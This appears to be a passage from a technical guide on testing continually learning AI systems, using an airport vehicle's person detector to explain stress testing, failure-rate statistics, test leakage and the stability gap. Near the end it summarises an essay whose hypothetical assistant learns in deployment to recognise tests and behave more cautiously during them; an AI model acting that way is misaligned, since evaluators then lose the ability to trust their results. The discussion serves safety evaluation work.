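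Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, to find likely near-collisions. They also developed a differential version, which runs two systems side by side and searches for the most likely scenario in which one fails and the other does not. They recommend it for regression testing. It also suits online learning well, because a tester could compare the current detector with a frozen copy of the approved one and find losses of competence in situations that nobody had thought to include in the test set.

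A learner rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may choose only those and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. Even without data on how close the car came to the pedestrian, the exploration algorithm Go-Explore found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning techniques could not solve.

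A rare critical situation makes this problem worse. Putting a person on the road alone lowers the learner's score by about 11.5 points, because the natural logarithm of 1 in 100,000 is about −11.5, so the learner would usually score higher by finding failures that involve carts. The tester should therefore start every simulation with the person already lying on the road and apply the likelihood only to the other conditions. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, discussed below, uses a similar starting point.

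The variety of failures also matters, because a thousand versions of one failure add little to a test set. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) compared search methods on the diversity and quality of the failures they found as well as on speed, which is a better standard than the number of failures alone.

### Estimating a failure rate from hard tests

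These searches find failures without showing how often they would happen. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues tried to find failures and also estimate how often they would happen. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves around the car under test, at the moments when those moves matter. Most moments in traffic involve no danger, so they removed those from the training data and joined up the rest, which cut 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. The learner then became good at causing crashes, while an ordinary reinforcement learner trained on all the data did not. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds on this approach and starts training from states that are already critical.

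In one simulated environment, the dangerous traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 per ten million tests to 3.21 per thousand. To recover the normal rate, Feng and colleagues multiplied each crash by a weight:

weight = probability of the scenario in normal traffic / its probability in the test traffic

The same correction works for staged scenes. Suppose 5% of people who collapse at the airport wear dark clothing, but testers use dark clothing in half their scenes. The detector misses 20% of the people in dark clothing and 1% of the others, so its miss rate in the test is 10.5%. To correct this, each missed person in dark clothing gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each other missed person gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The corrected miss rate is 1.95%.

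For a basic highway simulation, this method reached a set level of precision with about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The researchers then drove a real Lincoln car on two test tracks among virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each in normal traffic. The estimates were fairly rough, with a margin of error of plus or minus 30%.

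The saving depends on knowing how often each condition occurs in normal use. Feng and colleagues had large sets of driving data, but no airport has comparable data on the clothing of collapsed workers. If 20% of them wore dark clothing instead of 5%, the corrected miss rate would be 4.8%. Every crash that could happen in normal traffic must also be possible in the test traffic, because weighting the results can't account for crashes that never occur in the tests. The study varied other vehicles and the road layout, but not the weather.

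### Removing impossible and irrelevant cases

A search often exploits mistakes in the simulator or conditions that could never occur. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40°C, which they say "we can live with". In driving simulations the fault is often subtler, and the other drivers are too aggressive or don't react to the car being tested. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024) found in *SEAL* that simplistic search objectives cause this.

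A scene that could really happen is still useless as a test if no system could avoid the collision. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) requires scenes to be realistic and challenging but "not impossible to drive through safely". If the baggage vehicle needs seven metres to stop and a person first becomes visible four metres ahead, even a perfect detector can't prevent the collision. The collision may be a reason to lower the speed limit, but it isn't evidence that the system has forgotten anything.

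Before accepting a case that a search has found, a tester should check four things:

- The conditions can occur together.
- They are within the operating conditions.
- A competent system could have handled them. For example, a person looking at the same images can see the worker in time for the vehicle to stop.
- The failure remains when the tester changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the texture of the simulated road.

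The tester should not reject a case just because it is rare. The tester should also record the reason for every rejection, because a developer whose system keeps failing has an incentive to call the hard cases unrealistic.

### Checking that a simulated case stands in for a real one

Comparing average scores is not enough. Suppose the airport stages 100 scenes, builds a simulated version of each, and tests the same frozen copy on both. The detector passes 90 real scenes and 90 simulated ones, but the individual results look like this:

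| | Fails in simulation | Passes in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in reality | 2 | 8 |
| Passes in reality | 8 | 82 |

The averages match exactly, but the simulation predicted only two of the ten real failures. Picking ten scenes at random would have found one on average, so this simulation would be nearly useless for finding the scenes the detector gets wrong.

Agreement between simulation and reality can also vary with the conditions. Porter and colleagues propose a statistical method, Bayesian discrepancy modelling, that uses live results to estimate the probability that a simulation would match reality acceptably under each set of conditions. If the estimate were 95% for dry days and 60% for wet nights, the airport could rely mainly on simulation for dry days and save its staged trials for wet nights.

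To test retention, the simulation must also show a drop in performance when the detector has really got worse. Testers can check this by weakening a copy of the detector with long training on routine data alone, then running the approved and weakened copies on both the staged and simulated scenes. If the weakened copy does 20 percentage points worse than the approved one in the staged scenes but only two points worse in simulation, the simulation would hide most of the forgetting.

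A successful check may not stay valid for long if the detector keeps learning. A later version could start to rely on the glare of wet tarmac, which the simulator may draw badly, so the airport should repeat a few of the real comparisons on later versions. Haugh and colleagues argue that for simulations of autonomous systems, exploring many decisions quickly matters more than modelling the physical world in high resolution. This seems right for a route planner, but the results of a detector that works from camera images may depend on the details of the image.

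### Varying the cases within a situation

"A person lying in the road" covers many scenes. If every volunteer in the set wears a reflective vest and lies across the lane, the detector could lose its ability to recognise people in dark clothing without failing any test. The tester should vary clothing, posture, body size, distance, light, wetness and whatever partly hides the person. Changing one factor at a time in some of the scenes makes it easier to tell which one caused a failure.

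The Department of Defense recommends software that generates such variations automatically, a method called automatic domain randomization. The software varies the surroundings, such as lighting and weather, and features of the system, such as sensor noise. The guidebook warns that setting realistic ranges takes expertise and that badly chosen variations can bias the results. For instance, if the software chose clothing colours evenly from a colour chart, it would produce many purple jackets and few of the dark blue ones that airport workers wear.

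The set also needs harmless look-alikes, such as rubber cable covers, bags and tarpaulins. Without them, a detector that reported a person on every stretch of road would get a perfect score.

### Keeping part of the set hidden

Developers who can see every test case can tune the system to pass them all without making it much better at handling the situation. Porter and colleagues recommend defining the mission clearly for developers, but withholding the exact metrics and not letting them collect training data at the test locations. They also suggest that competitions to choose a system could use several sites and a random selection of the metrics.

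Developers still need some cases to diagnose problems, so it makes sense to split the test set into an open part and a hidden part. Somebody outside the development team should hold the hidden part and report scores for each situation without releasing the scenes. All images of one staged scene should go into the same part, because a hidden tenth view of a volunteer is hardly new if the developers already have the other nine.

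An online-learning system can also train on its own test. This happens if the vehicle drives through a staged trial with learning switched on. Other passing vehicles may record the volunteer and learn from the scene. The airport therefore needs to switch off learning on every vehicle nearby, mark the recordings and block them from all training stores. It should also search those stores for copies.

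Haugh and colleagues suggest a contest in which the simulated environment learns to defeat a system while the system learns to resist. This could be a good way to develop the detector, but the rare-case test set would have to exclude any case used in the contest and any failure that testers hand over for repair. Testers should keep back whole groups of related failures, rather than a few near neighbours of the ones they hand over, because the repair will probably cover those neighbours as well. Even a hidden set gradually becomes less useful with repeated testing, so the airport should hold some cases in reserve.

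### How many cases

The number of test cases needed depends on what the tester wants to show. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 299 cases is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If the system passes all 299, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures | Time for one vehicle to encounter that many people lying down |
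|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 8 years |
| 5% | 59 | 16 years |
| 1% | 299 | 82 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 820 years |

A fleet of a hundred vehicles would take about ten months to encounter 299 people, and the detector would change during that time. Testers can run one frozen copy of the detector on 299 recordings in an afternoon.

A test that allows no failures rejects many good systems. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would pass all 299 cases only 22% of the time. Allowing one failure requires 473 cases for the same confidence and raises that chance to about 32%. Tests alone can't establish much lower failure rates. Sparrow and colleagues make this point about systems containing explosives, for which the armed forces require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a million or one in ten million. Establishing a rate below one in ten million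 would take about 30 million trials without a failure, so approval has to rest partly on analysis of the design.

Detecting a loss is a different calculation. Suppose the detector's success rate is known to be 95% and the tester wants to notice a fall to 90%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the standard formula gives:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05)² ≈ 150

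The tester would report a fall in competence at 13 or more failures out of 150, when seven or eight are normal. Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact chance of detecting the fall is slightly lower, about 75%.

That calculation treats the earlier rate as known. If the tester has to estimate it from a separate sample, each version needs about 340 cases. Running both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number. If 8% of all cases pass on the older version but fail on the newer one, and 3% do the reverse, about 270 shared cases can detect the net fall of five points. Large losses need far fewer cases. Ten would reveal a fall from 95% to 50% about 95% of the time, so even a small set is worth running often.

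### When cases are near-copies

All these calculations assume independent cases. Playing one recording to a frozen copy 299 times normally gives the same result 299 times, which is evidence about one case. Slightly different versions of a scene are better than exact copies, but they still tend to pass or fail together. A rough correction is:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of cases, m is the number made from each scene, and ρ is the correlation between results for cases from the same scene. ρ is 0 if those results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

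Suppose the airport stages 30 scenes and films each from ten angles, giving 300 cases. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 55 independent cases, so passing all 300 would rule out a failure rate above about 5%, instead of 1%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 30 independent cases and the limit is about 9.5%.

When every case passes, the results cannot be used to estimate ρ. The detector's confidence scores may give some idea of it, but counting each scene once is more cautious. Thousands of simulated variations on a few scenes are good for finding weaknesses, but they are much weaker evidence of a low failure rate than their number suggests.

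Cases found by searching for failures don't count towards the 299 either, because the search selects difficult ones. The tester needs a separate random sample of cases that fit a written description of the situation, and the result applies only to such cases. If the description leaves out people in dark clothing, even 3,000 passes would provide no evidence about how the system handles them.

### The test mix and the real mix

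A good test contains a far higher proportion of rare cases than normal service does, which changes the meaning of some results. Porter and colleagues give the example of a system that travels ahead of soldiers and reports whether a route is mined. In a test on 100 mined and 100 clear routes, it detects 99 of the mined ones (99% sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 of the clear ones (95% specificity), so it is right on 97% of the test routes.

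Now suppose only one route in ten is mined. Out of 1,000 routes, the system gives 99 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so an alarm is right 69% of the time. If one route in a hundred is mined, it gives about 10 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so an alarm is right only 17% of the time. Porter and colleagues call these percentages the system's accuracy, but they describe only its alarms. Across all routes, the system would be right about 95% of the time in both cases.

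The system is the same in all these calculations, and it misses one mined route in a hundred. This makes sensitivity the better measure for comparing versions, as long as the mix of test cases stays the same. If the baggage vehicle's detector misses 20% of people in dark clothing and 1% of the others, its miss rate would rise from 4.8% to 8.6% if testers increased the share of people in dark clothing from 20% to 40%. The increase would look like forgetting, although the detector hadn't changed. Reporting the miss rate for people in dark clothing separately avoids this mistake.

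To judge how the detector would perform in service, the tester has to use the proportions of people and other objects it would meet there. Suppose it recognises 98% of people lying down and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of other encounters. In a test with equal numbers of people and other objects, it would be right 99% of the time. But if only one in 100,000 real encounters involves a person lying down, it would give about 100 false alarms for each correct one, so only about 1% of its alarms would be right. Staff could easily start dismissing the alarms, and if the detector learns from those dismissals, it could learn to ignore people.

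Porter and colleagues recommend calculating such figures for a range of frequencies when the real frequency is uncertain or changes. If collapses became ten times as common in a heatwave, about 9% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

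## Running the tests on a system that keeps changing

The baggage vehicle's detector updates about every 86 seconds. If a test of 299 recordings takes four hours, the detector will update about 167 times during the test, and the score will mix results from different versions. The tester therefore has to freeze one version for the test, then judge how long its result remains reasonably accurate for later versions.

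### The test procedure

1. Record a baseline. Before the system enters service, run the approved version on the whole rare-case test set and keep the result for each case.
2. Take a frozen copy of the current version. It should include everything that affects the output, such as the parameters, any stored memory, the alarm threshold and the software that prepares the images.
3. Run the rare-case test set on the copy, with the same settings as for the baseline.
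4. Compare the results, case by case, with the baseline and with the last approved version.
5. Store the version, the test data and the results together, so that somebody else can repeat the test exactly.

The vehicle can keep operating during the test. De Lange and colleagues suggest running the learner and the evaluator on separate processors, so that learning continues while the evaluator tests a snapshot of the learner. The result is then always late by the length of the test.

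Step 4 needs both comparisons because each can miss a loss that the other would show. If each approval allows a fall of two percentage points, the detector could lose 20 points over ten approvals without ever failing a comparison with the last approved version. A comparison with the baseline would show the whole loss, but not the loss of something the detector learned in service.

It helps to record the detector's confidence for each case as well as whether the case passed. If the alarm threshold is 0.5 and the detector's confidence that a shape is a person falls from 0.97 to 0.55, the case still passes, but the drop deserves attention.

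Testers should keep old versions of the system even when their scores are on file, because the test set will grow. Suppose a near miss involves a worker in a dark cape, and the airport stages similar scenes for the first time. Testers can tell whether the detector has forgotten such people or never recognised them only by running a stored copy of the approved version on the new scenes.

### How a test can teach the system

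*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluation scheme that freezes the system's weights during a test. This prevents the most obvious way for test cases to affect what the system learns, but there are others.

Some networks keep running averages of their inputs and use them to rescale new inputs. These averages can change even with the learning rate at zero, unless the tester switches the network into its evaluation mode. To detect such changes, the tester can compare checksums of the copy's complete state from before and after the test. The tester can also replay the first recording at the end and confirm that the output is identical.

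The second route is a replay memory. If the system stores what it sees during the test, it may train on those cases after learning resumes, so the copy needs its own memory, which the tester deletes afterwards. The third, slower route is through the vehicle's logs, which may contain the staged scenes and which a developer may use for training six months later. The marking and blocking of recordings described for staged trials has to cover every place the logs are stored.

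If the 299 test recordings leaked into training, even one pass over them could hide the effect of routine use altogether, because they contain as many people lying down as one vehicle would meet in 82 years. The detector might improve on those cases, but its scores on them would no longer show how it handles new ones.

Leaked tests can also make the system worse. Suppose the airport puts a dummy on the road, the vehicle stops, and a staff member truthfully records that nobody was there. Learning from that record would train the detector to treat a human shape on the road as a false alarm.

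### Measuring what the system has kept

Let A(i, n) be the percentage of cases of situation i that version n gets right. The baseline is the version recorded just after the system learned the situation, or the approved version if it learned it before service. The main measures are:

- **Retention** of situation i = A(i, now) − A(i, baseline). Some researchers use the ratio of the two instead.
- **Average forgetting** = the average of A(i, baseline) − A(i, now) over the situations learned earlier.
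- **Minimum accuracy** = the average, over the same situations, of the lowest A(i, n) since the baseline.
- **Worst-case accuracy** = (1/k) × accuracy on the current situation + (1 − 1/k) × minimum accuracy. Here k counts all the situations, including the one the system is learning now.
- **Windowed forgetting** = the largest fall between an earlier and a later test within any w consecutive tests, averaged over all the situations.

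De Lange and colleagues took average forgetting from earlier work and added the last three measures. In the invented results below, the vehicle's detector is learning to ignore rubber cable covers, and w is 3.

| Situation | Baseline | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Lowest since baseline | Retention | Largest fall in 3 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person lying down, strips visible | 98 | 97 | 90 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 90 | −2 | 8 |
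| Person lying down, dark clothing | 92 | 88 | 60 | 75 | 84 | 86 | 60 | −6 | 32 |
| Broken-down bus in the lane | 95 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 93 | −1 | 2 |
| Cable cover (now being learned) | 10 | 55 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 98 | – | – | 0 |

At test 5, the average score is 93.5% and average forgetting is only 3 points. Minimum accuracy (81%), worst-case accuracy (85.25%) and windowed forgetting (10.5 points) do indicate that something went wrong, but you can't tell from any of them that the detector missed 40% of people in dark clothing at test 2. A failure in one situation can go unnoticed in an average across situations, just as it can in an average across encounters, so the tester should always report the lowest score for each situation separately.

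Measures based on a system's worst moment are sensitive to noise, because an unlucky sample can look like a drop in performance. On one image dataset, De Lange and colleagues found windowed forgetting of 64.2 points over 100 updates when they used all the test images for each task. A sample of 1,000 images gave almost the same result (64.6), but a sample of 100 gave 71.6.

*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) studies language-model systems that change through an updated memory. It compares a system's current performance with its best since the baseline, to catch abilities that the system gained in that time and then lost. Calculating this exactly requires testing every intermediate version, so the paper approximates it by testing at selected intervals.

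### Alternating learning and testing

Baker and colleagues developed their measures in Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme started in 2018 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Five groups built systems for household robots, drones, driving, exploration and a strategy game. Each system went through simulated lifetimes that alternated between periods of learning one task and periods when the system was frozen and tested on all the tasks. "Condensed" lifetimes put all the practice at a task into one long period, while "dispersed" lifetimes split the same amount of practice into three shorter periods, with other tasks in between.

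Their measure of retention, performance maintenance, is the average change in a task's score from just after the system last practised it to the end of each later learning period on another task. Zero means no forgetting on average, and a negative value means a loss.

Retention was the hardest part. Of 18 system configurations, only three met the threshold for performance maintenance, while 13 met the threshold for using old skills on new tasks. Faster learning could also come with worse retention. One household-robot classifier learned much more efficiently than an alternative from the same group, but scored −20.8 for performance maintenance, compared with −0.4 for the alternative. A supplier's evidence that a system adapts quickly therefore doesn't show that it retains what it learned before.

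The scheme has a serious gap for rare critical situations, because performance maintenance covers a task only after the system has had a learning period on it during the simulated lifetime. If the detector learned before service to recognise people lying down but never encounters them afterwards, its score for them could fall from 98% to zero without affecting the measure, even though the fall would appear in the results of the evaluation periods. A tester can fix this by counting the training before approval as the first learning period for every required situation.

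A situation that returns only occasionally causes a different problem, because each return resets the baseline for comparison. Suppose the score starts at 98%, falls to 70%, recovers to 85% after one new example, and then falls to 60%. The measure records losses of 28 and 25 points, but not the overall loss of 38 points. This is another reason to keep the approved version in the comparison.

Baker and colleagues also tried to measure how quickly performance recovers when a task comes back. They dropped the measure because some systems never recovered and noisy scores made it hard to tell when others had. They advise starting with at least 11 simulated lifetimes, and more if possible, which is useful for judging a design before it enters service because a single good run could be luck.

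### The stability gap

Researchers used to test continual learners mostly at the end of each task. De Lange and colleagues tested after every update instead, and found sharp drops in performance on old tasks just after a new one began, followed by partial or complete recovery. They called this the stability gap.

Their main experiments used replay. In the hardest one, Split-MiniImagenet, a network learned 100 kinds of object in 20 groups of five, with about 200 updates for each group. Every update used equal numbers of new images and old ones from a memory of up to 10,000. At the end, the network's average accuracy over all the groups was 32.9%. But when the researchers checked after every update, the minimum accuracy on earlier groups averaged only 0.5%, worse than guessing among the 100 kinds. When they checked only every 1,000 updates, that figure appeared to be 3.6%.

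These minimums are averages of each group's own lowest point, so the groups needn't have failed at the same moment. And a network that ends at 32.9% would be of little use in service anyway. The results for handwritten digits are more worrying for a tester, because there the infrequent checks made the network look quite good:

| What the network learned | Minimum accuracy, checked every update | Every 10 updates | Every 100 updates | Every 1,000 updates |
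|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two at a time | 73.0% | 77.4% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Vehicles and animals, two kinds at a time | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 100 kinds of object, five at a time | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| The same objects in four picture styles | 9.6% | 11.0% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

Checks every 100 updates completely missed a fall to zero on one task in two of the five runs on vehicles and animals. The gap also appeared when the network saw each new example only once, which is closer to learning in service. With digits, performance fell by nearly 40 points within ten updates, although average forgetting at the end was only about 5 points.

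De Lange and colleagues' explanation fits the two-weight model, in which nothing opposed the first harmful update. A network that has learned its old tasks well makes almost no error on the replayed examples, so they produce almost no gradient, and the new task determines the first few updates. The replayed examples produce errors large enough to restore the old performance only after it has fallen. Penalties on changing important weights have the same weakness, because the penalty is zero until the weights have moved. In these experiments, replay worked at least partly by making the network relearn what it had just lost.

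This recovery depends on having enough old examples in memory. De Lange and colleagues found that networks with smaller memories recovered less well. The vehicle's memory would hold so few examples of people lying down that a sudden loss of competence might last for months.

However, the vehicle's work usually changes less than the tasks in these experiments. De Lange and colleagues tested the effect of task similarity by rotating images of digits between tasks. Minimum accuracy was 94.3% with rotations of 10 degrees and 69.2% with rotations of 80 degrees, although final average accuracy differed by only 6.6 points. A tester should therefore worry most about abrupt changes, such as the first snow or a move to a new terminal.

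### Later work on the gap

Better replay doesn't remove the gap. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven trained a network on all the old data as well as the new, and its performance on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task began. They argue that a path probably exists from the old weights to good new ones without a large loss along the way, but that ordinary gradient descent doesn't follow it. They tried to keep to such a path by removing the part of each update that conflicted with old tasks, but this brought no clear and consistent benefit.

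*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) found the same pattern in four reinforcement-learning algorithms that learned to balance a pole. The tasks differed only in how the agent's inputs represented the pole, and each update used equal amounts of experience from every task so far. Each algorithm's performance still dropped sharply after at least one change of task. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) reports the gap in large language models as well, when developers continue their general training on new text.

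The most convincing reduction comes from Harun and Kanan's *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023). They took a network that recognised 1,000 kinds of image and taught it 365 kinds of place in five sessions. They suspected the gap had two causes: a large initial error on the new categories and too much freedom to change the network. To reduce the initial error, they set the starting weights for each new category from examples of it and used gentler training targets. To limit the changes, they froze the outputs for old categories and trained only small additional sets of weights inside the network.

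Their measure of the gap is the average shortfall on old categories during learning, relative to a network trained on everything together. Over six orderings of the data, it was 0.020 with ordinary replay and 0.001 with the combined method. Final accuracy on the original 1,000 categories was 75.8% with ordinary replay and 77.7% with the combined method. But the gap measure averages over checks made every 50 updates, so it could miss a brief collapse. Half of the combined method also deals with new categories, which the vehicle's detector may never add.

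*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a simpler method: raising the weight of the new examples gradually from zero, which substantially reduced the temporary drop compared with an abrupt switch. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, reduced the drop with an optimiser that temporarily strengthens the network's responses when something unexpected occurs. They tested it with all the old data available, which an online-learning system would rarely have. None of these results justifies leaving out the tests around an abrupt change.

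### How often to test

For gradual losses, a tester can calculate an interval from four quantities:

- u, the number of updates a day
- s, the increase in the probability of a miss per update, taken from the fastest loss seen in trials
- λ, the number of rare critical situations a day
- H, the number of extra misses that the airport will accept, on average, before the next test

If a loss begins just after a test, the extra probability of a miss after x days is u × s × x. Adding this up over an interval of T days gives λ × u × s × T²/2 expected extra misses. The longest acceptable interval is therefore:

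T = √(2H / (λ × u × s))

For the vehicle, u is 1,000 and λ is 0.01. Suppose developers run a copy of the detector through a year of logged encounters and find that its fastest loss is two percentage points a day. Then s is 0.00002, and if H is 0.001, T is about 3.2 days. A test that takes half a day to run and act on would have to start every 2.7 days.

| Interval | Extra probability of a miss by the next test | Expected extra misses, one vehicle | Expected extra misses, 100 vehicles with one shared version |
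|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 points | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 7 days | 14 points | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 30 days | 60 points | 0.09 | 9 |

Doubling the interval quadruples the expected harm, because the detector gets worse for longer and encounters more people in that time. H should depend on how much harm a single failure would do. An airport might accept far more extra misses of stray suitcases than of people.

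The result is only as accurate as the estimate of s, and a year of logs may not contain the change that causes the fastest loss. It makes sense to use a higher value of s than any yet seen, and to run extra tests after a change of season, route, sensor or learning settings. If the workload varies, it is also better to schedule tests by the number of updates than by date, since a vehicle that does twice as much work may lose competence twice as fast.

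No practical test interval is short enough to catch a stability gap in time. The vehicle makes ten updates in less than 15 minutes, and the drop might be over before the next test. The only reliable protection is to stop untested versions from controlling the vehicle. One copy of the detector would learn while another, already tested, controlled the vehicle. The airport would put the learning copy in control only after it had passed the tests. The vehicle would adapt more slowly, and the arrangement would be close to periodic retraining.

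### Frequent simple checks and rarer thorough ones

Testing the full set every three days may be too expensive. Porter and colleagues, who advised against online learning, suggested an arrangement for programmes that adopt it anyway. It follows the way armed forces recertify the skills of human operators, with different tests for different levels of expertise. In Porter and colleagues' version:

- the unit that uses the system regularly runs a simple diagnostic, which checks that certain critical behaviours stay within set limits
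- at longer intervals, an expert at battalion level, probably a representative of the manufacturer, runs more detailed diagnostics
- at a rate set by the programme, all units receive the same formally tested upgrade, which brings them back into line with one another

They give no test intervals, numbers of cases or trial results, so the outline is sensible but incomplete. At the airport, the depot might test each vehicle on ten recordings every night, a specialist might run the full hidden set every month, and the manufacturer might return the whole fleet to one version twice a year.

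Ten recordings will usually reveal a fall in the success rate from 95% to 50%, but not a smaller loss. If three or more failures trigger an alarm, the nightly check would detect a fall to 90% only about 7% of the time. With ten fresh cases each night, a detector that still succeeded 95% of the time would trigger about four false alarms a year, and a fleet of a hundred would trigger more than one a night. Checking each alarm with a second set of ten cases would remove nearly all of these false alarms while still catching about 89% of the falls to 50%.

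The comparison with people is imperfect because a network can forget how to brake for one person on the road and still brake correctly for another in different clothes, which a human driver probably wouldn't do. The nightly recordings should therefore rotate through the situations at the top of the list of gaps.

### Fleets whose members learn separately

If a hundred vehicles learn separately, the airport soon has a hundred different detectors to test. Testing only a few gives weak assurance. If ten vehicles chosen at random all pass, the tester still can't be 95% confident that fewer than 24 of the hundred have a fault the test would detect.

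Even fleet members that encounter the same tasks can end up performing differently. In Baker and colleagues' driving simulations, one design went through 33 condensed lifetimes with the tasks in different orders. Its performance maintenance averaged −0.24, close to no loss, but the standard deviation was 5.73, so some lifetimes must have gone much worse than others. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) tested models learning biomedical tasks and likewise found that the drops at each change of task depended on the order. It recommends testing with several orders. A good average across a fleet is therefore weak evidence that any particular vehicle performs well.

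Each vehicle therefore needs its own baseline comparison and its own record of versions. Running the recordings on a hundred frozen copies mostly takes computing time, about four hours per copy or 400 hours in total, and many computers can share the work. Staged trials are harder to repeat for every vehicle. The airport could reserve them for vehicles whose results differ most from the rest, plus a few chosen at random.

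The periodic retraining that Porter and colleagues prefer would leave only one version to test and keep each vehicle from developing its own weaknesses. But if the test misses a fault, all hundred vehicles will have it. The money saved on separate tests would be well spent on a larger test of the shared version.

### Using the same test set again and again

A test set can become too easy even if nobody trains on it, because people use the results to choose between versions. Suppose developers test 20 candidate detectors on the same 100 cases, and each has a true success rate of 90%. If chance affects each score independently, the best will score about 95%. The developers will choose that one, but it will succeed on only 90% of new cases. In practice the candidates would tend to fail the same cases, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but it would grow with every round of selection.

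Automatically reversing every update that lowers the test score can have the same effect, because the test set then influences what the system learns. After thousands of updates, the detector may have kept its competence on the test cases but lost it on similar ones.

Several precautions help:

- Keep a stable group of cases for comparing versions, and regularly add new cases to the rest of the set. The tester can run each new case on the stored baseline, so that it has a fair comparison from the start.
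- Use one group of cases for automatic decisions and a different one for approval.
- Tell developers only whether the system passed, or give them rounded scores, unless they need more detail to fix a problem.
- Record every use of each case, and retire cases that have influenced many decisions.
- Once or twice a year, open a reserve group that nobody has used.

The reserve group also shows how much less reliable the old set has become. Suppose the current version gets 96% on the old cases and 89% on new ones, while the baseline gets 92% on both. The current version then looks four points better than the baseline on the old cases but is three points worse on the new ones. Without the baseline's scores, the current version's drop could be due to the new cases being harder.

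### When an evaluation goes out of date

People who test chatbots and other general AI models may soon face the same problem. They usually evaluate a fixed version and assume that the public will use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this assumption fails once a model updates its weights while in use. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often. It may also pick up dangerous knowledge from security researchers, or learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. After six months, the original safety report no longer describes the model that people are using.

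Continuous testing isn't enough, according to the essay, because the tests can become training data and teach the model to pass them. Testing frozen copies and keeping the test logs separate prevents this. But if the model has already learned in service to tell tests from ordinary use, a frozen copy will be able to as well, so tests should look as much like ordinary use as possible.

The essay is right that a test result loses value as the system keeps learning, but it sometimes overstates the problem. A result still has some value after the first update. How quickly it loses that value depends on what the system learns, and testers can measure the rate by comparing successive frozen copies of the system.

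For the leading chatbots, the argument was still mostly a warning when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it in January 2026. The author described periodic retraining, in which the weights stay fixed between releases while developers collect feedback to train later versions. The most advanced models did not yet learn continually at scale, and the author thought that was some way off.

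The essay sets aside systems that change only by storing information, since a harmful document is easier to delete than a harmful pattern in the weights. That distinction is less reassuring for a tester, because the language-model systems in *Is One Score Enough?* can lose abilities through memory updates even if their weights stay the same. Testing an assistant with an empty memory may reveal little about how it performs with six months of notes, so the frozen copy has to include the notes.

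The essay proposes limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it once it passes the limit. A limit on the change in results for rare critical situations would be more useful than one on the change in parameters. Measuring drift in the parameters alone would be a mistake, because a larger change in them can have a smaller effect on those results. In the two-weight model, raising one weight by 0.1 changes the output on the rare case by 0.1, while raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 moves the parameters further but leaves that output unchanged.

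## Keeping rare cases in the learning

When a test shows that the baggage vehicle's detector has become worse at recognising people lying down, the quickest repair is to restore an earlier version. This also discards everything useful the detector has learned since. If the restored version keeps learning from the same routine data, it will probably lose the same competence again, so a lasting repair has to change how the detector learns. Developers can keep rare cases in its training data, restrict changes to the weights those cases depend on, or leave the old detector unchanged and store new learning separately.

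### Why an ordinary replay memory fails

Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, set out a general procedure for online learning with replay:

1. Take a small batch of new examples and calculate the loss on them.
2. Draw a batch at random from the stored examples and calculate the loss on those.
3. Update the weights to reduce a × (loss on new examples) + (1 − a) × (loss on stored examples).
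4. Repeat these steps a few times for the same new batch, with a fresh draw from memory each time.
5. Decide which new examples to store and which old ones to discard.

New examples got a share of the weight, a, equal to 1 divided by the number of classes (categories such as "cart" or "person") seen so far. With ten classes, that share would be a tenth. Giving new and stored examples equal weight consistently worked less well.

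For a rare case, the last step matters most. Suppose the vehicle keeps its latest 10,000 encounters, or ten days of work. There is about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) that none of them involves a person lying down.

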